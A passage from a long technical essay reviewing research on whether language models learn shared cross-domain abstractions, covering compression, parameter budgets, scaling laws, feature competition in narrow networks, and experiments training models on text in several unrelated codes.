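Sharing saves space only if L < S(1 − 1/m). With two fields, the link must cost less than half as much as the structure. With ten, it can cost up to 90% as much. A link that costs as much as the structure itself never pays, however many fields there are. (The earlier count for the logistic equation charged both arrangements for the labels, so sharing was bound to win there. Here a separate copy needs no link, because it is already in the field's own terms.)

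A tight parameter budget therefore favours close correspondences, such as the one between bacterial growth and human population growth, more than remote ones, where the vocabularies differ and the link takes more parameters to store. Chain reactions may be an unusually easy case, because they occur in so many subjects that m is large.

The inequality doesn't include the model's size. A tighter budget makes each saved bit matter more, which strengthens the pressure to share when links take few bits and to keep separate copies when links take many. A larger model would have room for the 200 extra bits in the second row, but there would have to be some other reason to use them. One possible reason is that a shared structure lets a model use what it learned from a well-documented field to predict text in a field with few documents.

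The savings are also tiny compared with the size of a large model, as the count for the logistic equation showed. A model short of parameters could free far more of them by dropping obscure facts. The evidence that abstractions need few parameters therefore counts against both Hinton's argument and the claim that models are too small.

The calculation also assumes that training produces the more compact arrangement. Training does not compare storage schemes, and it can leave a network with duplicates that would take less room if merged.

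### Compression by forgetting

A model with limited capacity can also discard knowledge. Lossy compression discards whatever matters least for its purpose, as a JPEG file omits slight variations in colour that people hardly see. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Henry Conklin, a researcher at Princeton, argues that a lossy format is "forced to abstract", because discarding incidental detail brings things with the same function closer together. Vervet monkeys, for example, sort predators into eagles, snakes and leopards, and have one alarm call for each. The other monkeys should respond in the same way whichever eagle is overhead.

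This supports Hinton's general idea, but which details are incidental depends on the purpose. Learning what compost heaps have in common helps a model predict text on the thousands of pages about them, while learning what they share with bombs helps it predict very few tokens. A lossy compressor could well discard the similarity to bombs and keep good but unconnected accounts of the two.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured how far language models compress what they read. They compared two quantities, both of which they estimated from a model's internal representations Z. One is the information that the representations keep about the input X, written I(X;Z). The other is the information they carry about the text that follows, Y, written I(Y;Z). The ratio

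I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

measures how close the model is to optimal compression. If a representation kept four bits about the input and carried three bits about what comes next, the ratio would be 0.75. At a ratio of 1, the model would keep nothing that didn't help with prediction.

The researchers used 10,000 samples of web text to study published copies of the OLMo2 models saved at intervals during training. In the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, training had two phases. The representations first gained information about the coming text, then slowly lost information about the input that did not help predict what came next. The second phase took up most of the training and began at about the time the loss stopped falling quickly.

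Models that compressed more also tended to perform better. Across 47 open models from six families, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the coming text had almost no correlation with performance (0.08), but the amount kept about individual input tokens had a negative one (−0.38). This fits the view that forgetting detail helps a model generalise, though better training data might improve both the compression and the scores.

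The effect of model size fits poorly with Hinton's argument. If a shortage of parameters forced models to compress, the smallest OLMo2 model, with 1 billion parameters, should have compressed the most. It went through the first phase normally but failed at the second, where it wavered and drifted slowly away from optimal compression. It also devoted more of its representations to individual tokens and less to their context than the larger models did. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need some minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

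The paper thus supports the argument that compression produces general knowledge, but weakens the argument that a tight budget produces compression. It can't settle the matter, because Hinton meant how much knowledge the parameters hold, while the researchers measured how much detail of the input survives in the numbers passed between layers. A network can have too few parameters to store much knowledge and still carry useless detail from layer to layer, perhaps because it takes parameters to work out which details are useless. The measurements also cover at most four tokens of context, so they mostly capture local patterns of wording. A model could score well on them even if it represented saturating growth separately for bacteria and for sales.

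### Why spare parameters might help

Gwern (2024) takes the opposing view in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He observes that language models can memorise whole pages after training on them once, yet still make baffling mistakes, while people forget nearly everything they read and generalise well. He proposes that "too-extensive memorization is the enemy of abstraction". In his account, ordinary training leads a network to the nearest low-loss solution, which mixes memorised answers with statistical shortcuts. He suggests that brains avoid this because they have vastly more connections than their experience requires.

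A network with more parameters than it needs can simply store its training data, but adding parameters does not always make it generalise worse. Gwern cites double descent, in which a network's performance on new data first improves with size, then gets worse, and then improves again.

Fitting a curve to ten noisy measurements shows how this can happen. A straight line, with two adjustable numbers, may miss a real bend in the data. The worst size is one just large enough to fit the noise. With ten adjustable numbers, a curve can pass through all ten points in only one way, and it usually swings wildly between them. With a thousand, countless curves pass through every point, and a fitting method that favors small values for those numbers can find a smooth one.

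Double descent also occurs when the amount of data changes. Morris and colleagues' networks did worst on new text when the dataset roughly matched their capacity, so a network can do better with either much more or much less data relative to its capacity. With much more data than it can memorise, it has to rely on patterns, as Hinton says. If it instead has far more parameters than the data require, many solutions are possible, and training may settle on a simple one, as Gwern hopes. The two arguments are compatible as long as each is applied only to its own case. Current language models are well within Hinton's case because they train on far more data than they can memorise.

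Gwern's other main evidence is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In the original experiments, a small network learned a simple arithmetic operation from part of the table of answers. In addition modulo 97, for example, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 answers of about 6.6 bits each, so storing it without using the rule takes about 62,000 bits. The network soon gets every training example right and almost everything else wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to get the remaining sums right too, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a procedure that works for all of them.

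The network had room to memorise its examples, so lack of space can't explain why it went on to learn a rule. Regularisation, meaning methods that discourage complicated solutions, helps it do so. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Memorised answers tend to need large parameters, so the shrinking gradually favours the simpler rule. Hinton's pressure to compress also applies here, but it comes from the training method and would act on a network of any size.

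Gwern also mentions that a small parameter budget could hinder abstraction, because memorising too many facts can leave a network too little room for the general rule to form. He cites work in which adding a pure memorisation task interfered with grokking. Most training text for language models is full of arbitrary names, dates and numbers. This is probably the best mechanism proposed for the claim that current models are too small, because it explains how a shortage of room for facts could prevent an abstraction that itself needs very little room.

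The evidence from human memory is less convincing. Gwern discusses Solomon Shereshevsky, who had an extraordinary memory but struggled to recognise faces, apparently because he remembered exactly how each had looked before. Yet Gwern also notes that people who memorise material by spaced repetition, reviewing it at increasing intervals, seem to understand it better, so remembering a great deal need not hinder abstraction.

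### How a catapult would work

Waiting for grokking in a full-sized language model would be impossibly expensive. Gwern's remedy is to use a large learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Picture the loss as a landscape in which every position is one setting of the parameters and lower ground is better. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss is roughly cx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point and c is how sharply the valley curves. A training step with learning rate η changes the distance as follows:

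x → (1 − ηc)x

Suppose η = 0.1. In a wide valley with c = 5, each step halves the distance to the bottom, so the network settles there. In a narrow valley with c = 30, the factor is −2, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands twice as far away on the other side. The network then leaves the valley, which is the catapult. It can settle only where c is less than 2/η, which is 20 here.

Gwern thinks general solutions occupy wide valleys in the loss landscape, because many parameter settings carry out the same simple procedure. Memorised solutions need precise values, so he thinks they occupy narrow valleys. If so, large training steps will throw the network out of narrow valleys and leave it in wide ones, though researchers disagree about how reliably a valley's width predicts generalisation. Gwern would alternate large steps, which find new valleys, with small ones, which reach the bottom.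 He thinks spare parameters help by providing smooth paths from poor solutions to distant good ones.

He expects that once a huge network has found the general solution, developers could prune the network to a much smaller size. A model might therefore have ample room to hold an abstraction but too little to find it. This possibility is the strongest form of the claim that models are too small, and it makes his argument compatible with the evidence that abstractions take up little room.

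### What Gwern would test

Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic, where language models of 2024 still made odd mistakes on hard problems. An experimenter would test only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, because success on easy ones would hide the difference between a true procedure and a collection of tricks. The experimenter would then train small models on many different schedules and look for one under which the error on the hard problems falls faster as training grows, even if it starts higher. For instance, an error of 3C^(−0.2), where C is the amount of computation, is higher than C^(−0.1) until C reaches about 59,000, and lower after that. Finally, the experimenter would look inside the network trained on that schedule for a valid arithmetic procedure.

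He imagines a full-scale model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, all active for every token. It would train on only about 100 million words, chosen for variety and stripped of repetition. With 100 trillion parameters, it would have a million parameters per word. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 are far from this design because they use a small part of their parameters for each token and train on far more text.

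Gwern calls the proposal speculative and labels his confidence in it "unlikely". When he wrote, he knew of essentially no research on language models of more than 10 trillion parameters. A negative result would be hard to interpret because he expects such a model to look like a failure for much of its training, so a supporter could always say that the experimenter had stopped too early or chosen poor settings. A positive result would not show that size was responsible unless the experimenter also tried the same schedule and data with smaller networks. Arithmetic is also a single subject, so a network could master it without learning any abstractions that ecology and marketing share.

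### Synapses and parameters

Both arguments rely on a comparison with the brain. In his 2023 New Yorker profile of Hinton, reprinted with annotations by Scanlan, Joshua Rothman writes that the brain has some eighty billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses between them. By that count, the brain has about 36 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has total parameters, and nearly a thousand times as many as it has active parameters.

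This gap fits several quite different explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them. Hinton told Bartlett that models must find analogies to make up for it. In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he told Scott Pelley that chatbots know far more than a person despite the gap, which suggests that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Gwern thinks people generalise so well because of the brain's surplus.

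It also isn't clear that a synapse and a parameter are comparable units. Gwern notes that many findings in neuroscience seem to make one synapse worth thousands of parameters. By that conversion, GPT-3, which had about 0.1 trillion parameters, would amount to less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain. He asks what other 99,999 things a brain can do that each need a whole GPT-3. Either the conversion is wrong or brains have far more connections than they need.

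Some evidence suggests that the brain has more connections than it needs. Children can recover remarkably well after surgeons remove half of the brain, and brain size has only a modest relation to intelligence. But this doesn't show that the extra connections help people generalise. If half a brain is nearly as good as a whole one, the second half can't be adding much. Gwern could reply that even half a brain has far more connections than it needs.

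Comparing the number of connections with the amount of experience is more useful, and here Hinton largely accepts Gwern's premise. He told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that people live for only about two billion seconds and have many connections, while language models fit trillions of examples into about a trillion connections. A person therefore has some 50,000 connections for each second of life, while a model has less than one for each example. Hinton concluded that brains and models are "solving somewhat different problems", and that the brain may use a different learning method, suited to little experience and many connections.

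The human brain, with a vast number of connections and little data, can form abstractions that span fields. The number of connections may not be the reason, because brains also differ from language models in how they learn, what evolution has built into them, and what they can see and touch. The brain also doesn't give us a target for the size of a model.

### A hundred times larger

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but that he did not believe it would transform everything. He thinks the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He doubts that evolution explains the difference, because people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these skills are too recent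 for evolution to have prepared us for them. He suspects that people have a better way of learning. He also said that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human ability harder to copy.

Many people took this to mean that progress from scaling was over. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever clarified a few days later that scaling would keep producing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

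Sutskever was talking about data, computation and parameters together, not parameters alone. His view is a judgement rather than an experimental result. It predates the models of 2026, and he declined to describe the learning principle he has in mind. Kimi K3 enlarged a hundredfold would have 280 trillion parameters, more than Gwern's largest proposal, but Gwern wouldn't expect it to generalise like a person if it trained in the usual way on the usual text. If Gwern is right, comparisons between ordinary small and large models understate what spare parameters could do, because none of those models trained in a way that would take advantage of them.

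## What does a smaller model fail to learn, even with unlimited data?

Larger models still predict text better than smaller ones with ordinary training, even if that training wastes spare parameters, as Gwern believes. Training a smaller model on more text can close part of the gap, but the rest appears to be permanent. Recent experiments suggest that smaller models mainly fail to learn things that are rare in the training text or that take many features to represent.

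### The loss that more data cannot remove

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The usual form is

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. L₀ is the loss of a perfect predictor, so it should equal the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss that a model with N parameters would have even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from stopping after D tokens.

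Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that this formula fitted them poorly, partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is

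L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but the size term stays. The two fits disagree about L₀ and the effect of data, yet they give nearly the same values for the size term:

| Parameters | Size term in nats, original fit | Size term in nats, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.360 | 0.357 |
| 10 billion | 0.165 | 0.160 |
| 100 billion | 0.075 | 0.072 |
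| 1 trillion | 0.035 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters removes a little more than half of the remaining loss. According to the refit, a model with 10 billion parameters needs only about 100 billion tokens to outperform a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unlimited data.

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models in the data, so they are less certain than the decimals suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for formulas that fit the data at least as well as the standard method's formula. They extended these formulas to 300 times the largest computing budget in each set. Under the most pessimistic formulas, reaching the same loss then took 14 to 146 times as much computation as under the most optimistic ones. The size exponent also depends on what counts as a parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness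 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a case in which including the embedding table raised the exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

Even an exact size term wouldn't show what the smaller model is missing. The term shrinks by about 0.2 nats per token between 1 and 10 billion parameters, but this is an average. The smaller model might be slightly worse at every token, or it might be 4 nats worse at one token in twenty, where it lacks a particular fact or skill, and just as good at the rest.

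### Which features a narrow network keeps

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what smaller models fail to learn. They start from the scaling law, but the exponents they quote, 0.46 and 0.51, seem to be the ones Hoffmann and colleagues reported for how the best model size and amount of data grow with the computing budget. Their argument also works with the correct exponents. When a developer splits a budget between size and data in the best way, the two reducible terms are about equal under the refit, so the loss above L₀ is about 1.95 A/N^α. For a smaller model with unlimited data, only the size term remains. A model about seven times larger, trained with this split, therefore matches the lowest loss the smaller one can reach, and a still larger model beats it.

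To see which abilities make up the difference, Huang and colleagues built a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A network receives 1,024 random numbers and performs one of 32 tasks. Each task asks for several weighted sums of these numbers, and each sum corresponds to a direction in the input, called a feature of that task. The network first reduces its input to N numbers, in the same way for every task, and then computes the answer from those N numbers using weights specific to the task. All its operations are linear, so a network of width N can preserve N directions and loses the rest.

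The value of a feature depends on how often its task comes up and how strongly the answer depends on it. Huang and colleagues define its utility as

u = πλ,

where π is the frequency of the task and λ the strength of the feature. They prove that the lowest loss belongs to the network that keeps the N features with the highest utility. For any choice of N directions, the best output weights leave an error equal to the total strength of the features outside them. Weighting each task's error by its frequency gives the total loss, which is the sum of the utilities of all the discarded features. The network minimises that sum by keeping the largest ones.

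Suppose there are just two tasks, one that makes up 85% of the examples and one that makes up 15%, and that each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The utilities rank as follows:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, strongest | 0.850 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.213 |
| 3 | Rare task, strongest | 0.150 |
| 4 | Common task, third | 0.094 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.053 |
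| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.038 |

A network of width 2 learns nothing about the rare task, although it would learn that task's two strongest features if trained on it alone. The failure therefore comes from competition with the common task. A network of width 3 learns the rare task's strongest feature before the common task's third-strongest. Tasks with many features of similar strength are affected most, since each feature contributes only a little.

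Trained networks followed the predicted order closely. When every task had a single feature of equal strength, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most frequent tasks. In some runs extended from 100,000 steps to a million, the error on tasks that hadn't fitted into the network stayed near that of a constant guess.

### Learning a rare task and forgetting it again

The theorem describes the best solution for a given width, and Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches that solution. Each training step adjusts the parameters to suit the current batch, so a narrow network can learn a little about a rare task when it appears and then lose what it learned during the following steps.

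Their simplest example has one neuron and two tasks. The neuron points almost entirely along the common task's direction, at a small angle θ towards the rare one. Each step on the common task multiplies that angle by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so after G such steps the angle is

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G θ₀.

If η is 0.001 and the rare task appears once every 1,280 steps, only 8% of what the neuron learned is left when the task next appears, so the neuron has to relearn almost all of it each time.

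A wider network avoids this because a task changes the parameters only while the network still makes errors on it. Once the network has learned the main features of the common tasks, those tasks produce weak updates that no longer erase everything else. A rare feature survives if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature that would otherwise fit in the network.

The researchers tested this account by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting many examples at once, which kept its overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, the feature appeared after each batch and then faded. Wide networks kept enough of it to build on in the next batch. Longer gaps did some harm at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Utility alone can't explain this, because the gaps changed neither the frequency of the task nor the strength of its features.

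Huang and colleagues conclude that memorising can help a network to abstract, since it must retain rare examples long enough to find the rule behind them. Gwern thinks extensive memorising prevents abstraction, but both accounts support using larger networks.

### Injecting new tasks into language models

Real text is much messier than 32 linear tasks, so Huang and colleagues also trained five language models with the open OLMo design on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models had roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and differed mainly in width.

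The researchers inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into the training text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. A comparison example consists of two of these tokens and a third that indicates whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In "address analyze pony", "pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". In modular addition, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two tokens' numbers modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models saw only half of them during training. To answer the other half reliably, a model has to discover the hidden order or arithmetic.

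Across the runs, the frequency of the examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ per token down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is one example in every ten batches. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and above, models of all sizes learned comparison. Small and large models with the same loss on ordinary text did about equally well on the task, and the larger ones only learned it faster. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one example in about 4.2 million tokens, the smaller models at first did about as well as larger ones with the same loss, but then stopped improving one after another. The larger models kept improving, including on pairs they had never seen. Modular addition was harder. Only larger models with frequent examples learned to answer new pairs, and they did so through grokking.

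Spacing mattered here too. The models did worse when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch, although the total was the same.

Huang and colleagues then looked inside a model that had learned comparison and found a single direction along which the 100 tokens lay in their hidden order. To check that the model used this direction, they gave one token the position of another along it. In 96% of cases, the model answered as if it had read the other token. For modular addition, they counted Fourier modes, wave-like patterns that represent numbers as positions on a circle and make it easy to add with wrap-around. Larger models, and models trained with more frequent examples, had clearer versions of these features and acquired them sooner.

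The evidence for interference comes from gradients, the directions in which a batch pushes the parameters. The researchers selected the neurons most involved in comparison and measured the cosine similarity between each batch's gradient and the direction that would best improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In batches with task examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million one. For the part of the gradient that came from ordinary text, the similarity was practically zero in the 1-billion model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million one.

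Ordinary text disturbed the small model's task neurons much more, as the theory predicts. But the similarity was positive, so on average the text pushed these neurons towards the task. The only evidence for harm is therefore the large swings from batch to batch, and it covers one task and three model sizes.

Huang and colleagues don't present their account as complete, because larger models may also be able to represent more functions and learn more from each example. They didn't test models larger than 4 billion parameters, extreme task frequencies or heavily overtrained models. However, the 20-million-parameter model was trained on more than 7,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation for making the best use of a computing budget is about 20. The tasks are also isolated by design. Comparing hidden numbers is the same operation as comparing written numerals, which are common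 in ordinary text, but the experiment doesn't show whether any model reused what it had learned from numerals.

### Three thousand exposures to the same fact

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether longer training can make up for small size. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them after training on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a network's capacity, but no web text competed with the biographies for that capacity.

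The change from failure to success was abrupt. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. There was a similar jump when the models had to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts.

Gu and colleagues compare a model's capacity to a knapsack that training fills with whatever lowers the loss most. If the loss on web text falls as AM^(−α), where M is capacity in bits, one additional bit spent on web text saves about αAM^(−α−1). A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough to save more than that. The threshold frequency is therefore

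f ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

In a test with 10,000 biographies that appeared with widely varying frequency, the exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. This means a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer.

Conversely, doubling the frequency of a fact should help as much as making the model about 1.8 times larger. Gu and colleagues discarded three quarters of the biographies but kept the total share of biographical text unchanged, so each remaining person appeared four times as often. A model with 410 million parameters had recalled almost nothing before this change because it was too small, but afterward it recalled 23.5% of the full set, nearly all of the quarter that remained.

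### What if two fields share a feature?

Huang and colleagues assume that different tasks depend on unrelated directions, so they don't consider structures that several fields share. Their proof can be extended to such structures, though the extension is an inference and not one of their results. It relies on a matrix that adds up the contributions of all the tasks:

M = Σ πₖλₖⱼ bₖⱼbₖⱼᵀ, summed over tasks k and features j,

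where bₖⱼ is the direction of a feature. The best network of width N keeps the N directions in which M is largest (its top eigenvectors). This holds whether or not the tasks' directions are related. If two tasks use the same direction, their utilities simply add.

Suppose a network has room for one feature. Saturating growth has a utility of 0.01 in ecology and 0.01 in marketing, while the names of soil bacteria, needed only in ecology, have a utility of 0.015. If the network represents saturating growth along the same direction in both fields, its utilities add up to 0.02, so the network keeps it and drops the names. If the directions are unrelated, saturating growth is two separate features with a utility of 0.01 each, so the network keeps the names and loses saturating growth in both fields.

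Partial overlap can be enough. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the best single direction lies midway between them and has a utility of 0.01(1 + c). This exceeds 0.015 when c is greater than 0.5, meaning the two directions are less than 60 degrees apart.

The advantage grows with the number of fields. A structure with a utility of 0.001 in each of thirty fields would have a total utility of 0.03 if the fields shared it. A narrow network should therefore learn a shared structure before single-field details that matter more in their own field, which agrees with Hinton's view. But if each field represents the structure separately, it would be among the first things a narrow network leaves out, and only a larger network would learn it.

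However, inputs in the regression problem always contain independent values along both directions, so a network that merged the directions would confuse the two values. Language is different, because a page about sales seldom mentions the number of bacteria in a dish. A language model could therefore connect both vocabularies to one feature without confusion, even if they began as unrelated directions. But the theorem gives no reason to think that training will produce this merger.

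### An earlier theory of skills and scale

Three years before, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed that larger models learn rarer things. In their theory, knowledge consists of discrete units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm, which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. Suppose the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−α−1) and that each takes C parameters. A network with N parameters learns the first n = N/C quanta, and its remaining loss comes from all the others:

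Σ k^(−α−1) over k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α ∝ N^(−α).

This is the size term of the scaling law. A smooth curve can thus hide thousands of small jumps, each occurring when a network becomes large enough to learn one more quantum.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 artificial tasks of widely varying frequency. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Networks failed at each task below a rough size and succeeded above it, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models was much weaker. The researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients to roughly identify the quanta behind them. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. Predictions for most tokens also improved at several model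 sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues thought discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption, and suggested that quanta might depend on one another.

Later work supports that suggestion. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked performance on 91 simple tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy threshold on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They mostly learned combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the parts. The similarity broke down when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of the shared threshold.

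In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) revised the theory so that the order in which a network learns skills depends on their difficulty as well as their frequency. A skill's priority is p/κ, where p is how often the data require it and κ is how hard it is to learn, given what the network can already do. Learning one skill can make another easier, so the order may change during training.

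They tested this on pairs of logical tasks in which one builds on the other, varying only how often each appeared. When the two appeared about equally often, networks learned the simpler task first and reused it as a step towards the more complex one. When the complex task appeared five times as often as the simpler one, most networks learned it first, apparently through a direct shortcut.

Unlike the quantization model, Huang and colleagues' theory allows a network to learn part of a task and accounts for the strength of each feature. It also explains how a small network loses what it has begun to learn, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. In all of these theories, a small model drops the least useful things first.

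### Are cross-domain abstractions common or rare?

Saturating growth should have a high total utility if a model treats it as one structure. Minniti and colleagues expect language models to learn such widely used routines early and build specialised skills on top of them. The same should hold for feedback, equilibrium and diminishing returns. Current models are probably large enough to learn abstractions of this kind.

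But an abstraction's value during training depends on how much it adds to what the model has already learned. As in the experiment with the frequent complex task, a model may learn bacterial growth and sales separately, each directly from the many documents about it. A shared feature could then correct few errors, except in subjects with few documents.

Other correspondences are rare by any count. If 100 documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens point out that two obscure theories have the same form, that is one mention per 150 billion tokens, roughly 3,600 times rarer than the rarest task in the OLMo runs. Larger models should have an advantage in learning these correspondences because they can retain rarer material. However, they could still only memorise the statement that the two theories match, and keep a separate representation of each theory.

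## Do models unify a structure that they meet in different forms?

Several research groups have tested how readily training merges separate representations of one structure. They trained networks on the same kind of English text written in two or more unrelated codes. A network that has learned one code only needs to learn which symbols match in the second. Training that started from random weights usually failed to merge two codes, and a network with 7 billion parameters did no better than a small one.

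### The same text in unrelated codes

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, made their codes by cloning a vocabulary of V = 16,384 tokens. In code j, counting from zero, the token with number t becomes

t → t + jV.

If "growth" is token 5,000 in the first code, it is token 21,384 in the second and 37,768 in the third. Each number has its own row in the embedding table, and the rows start with unrelated random values, so at first nothing in the network indicates that the three numbers stand for the same word. Each passage appears in only one code, and each code gets an equal share of the text. The text has the same grammar, word frequencies and subject matter in every code.

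Howe and Wingate trained networks of six sizes, from 1.1 million to 0.98 billion parameters, on about 131 billion tokens of web text. That is between 6 and 5,000 times the amount usually recommended for networks of these sizes, so too little training is unlikely to explain their results.

They measured the slowdown from adding codes as the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss with c codes, divided by the number needed with one. A network with 41.9 million parameters and eight codes had a slowdown of 5.0 at a loss of 4.5 nats. The slowdown would have been close to 1 if the network had merged the codes, and should have been about 8 if learning one code had not helped it learn the others at all, because each code supplied only an eighth of the text. The network therefore seems to have shared only a little between the codes.

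The final loss also rose with the number of codes. A network with 14.7 million parameters ended at 3.93 nats with one code, 0.15 nats higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. In a network 67 times larger, with nearly a billion parameters, the loss was still about 0.15 nats higher with two codes than with one, and between 0.35 and 0.44 higher with eight.

Cloning the vocabulary also adds parameters, because each code needs its own rows in the input and output tables. With eight codes, the network grew from 14.7 million to 73.4 million parameters but did worse than the single-code version.

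### A merged solution fits in the same network

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that these results don't come from small networks lacking the capacity to handle several codes with shared machinery.

In one experiment, they gave matching tokens identical starting values and let those values change independently during training. These networks learned as fast as the single-code network and reached the same loss. In the other, they trained a network on one code for a million steps and then duplicated its input and output rows to create two, four or eight codes. The loss jumped, but returned to the single-code level within about 2,000 steps.

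The layers between the input and output tables were the same size as in the networks that had failed. Those networks therefore had room for a merged solution, which training can maintain but did not find from unrelated starting values. The penalty at a billion parameters is no evidence that spare parameters help training find the merged solution, though Gwern has in mind far more parameters per word of text.

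Capacity still determines how much this failure raises the loss. Howe and Wingate kept English in the first code and varied the content of the second. The loss on the first code levelled off above the baseline when the second held English or Russian, but matched the baseline when the second held random tokens. Random tokens have almost no structure to learn, so they left the capacity free for English. The second copy of English used capacity because the network learned its structure all over again.

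### Showing a network that the codes match

Some real text, such as translations or a textbook that works the same problem in two notations, helps models connect different forms of the same content. Howe and Wingate imitated this with paired data. In part of the training text, each passage appeared twice in a row, first in one code and then in another.

The networks learned to translate almost perfectly. In the 14.7-million-parameter network, the loss on the second half of each pair fell below 0.04 nats within about 60,000 steps and eventually approached 0.002. Yet for most of the numbers of codes tested, the loss on ordinary passages didn't improve. A network could translate sentences from one code to another and apparently still use separate knowledge to predict text in each. If the same holds for fields, a model could correctly restate a result about bacteria as one about sales without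 using what it knows about bacteria to predict text about sales.

With eight codes, paired data helped. In the network with nearly a billion parameters, the penalty stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 nats when pairs made up no more than a quarter of the data, and fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 nats once they made up half. But with two codes, more pairs raised the penalty from 0.15 to 0.24 nats.

Weight decay lowered this threshold, but it made no difference without paired data. When three quarters of the data were pairs, strong weight decay brought the six-code network's loss down to about 4.07 nats, while the five-code network's loss stayed at 4.34. The best eight-code network reached 4.035, lower than the 4.086 of an ordinary network with only two codes. This fits weight decay's role in grokking. But Howe and Wingate found no clear matching rise in the similarity of the six-code network's internal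 representations, so that network may have lowered its loss without fully merging the codes.

They also tried a more forceful method, adding a training objective that compares the network's middle-layer activity on different passages. The objective rewards the network for representing a passage similarly in two codes and differently from 31 other passages. The table shows the results for the network with 14.7 million parameters. The ordinary penalties for six and eight codes are calculated from the reported percentages.

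| Codes | Penalty in nats, ordinary training | Penalty with alignment objective | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | none |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

The failure with two codes depends on the settings. When the objective compared 512 passages at a time instead of 32, the penalty for two codes shrank by about 43%.

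Howe and Wingate don't know why every method works better with more codes. Hinton's argument and the earlier calculation of when sharing saves space both suggest that eight copies create more pressure to share than two. But the copied starting values show that a link between even two codes takes little capacity. The network could have saved capacity by merging two codes, but training didn't merge them.

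### Biographies, questions and Chinese

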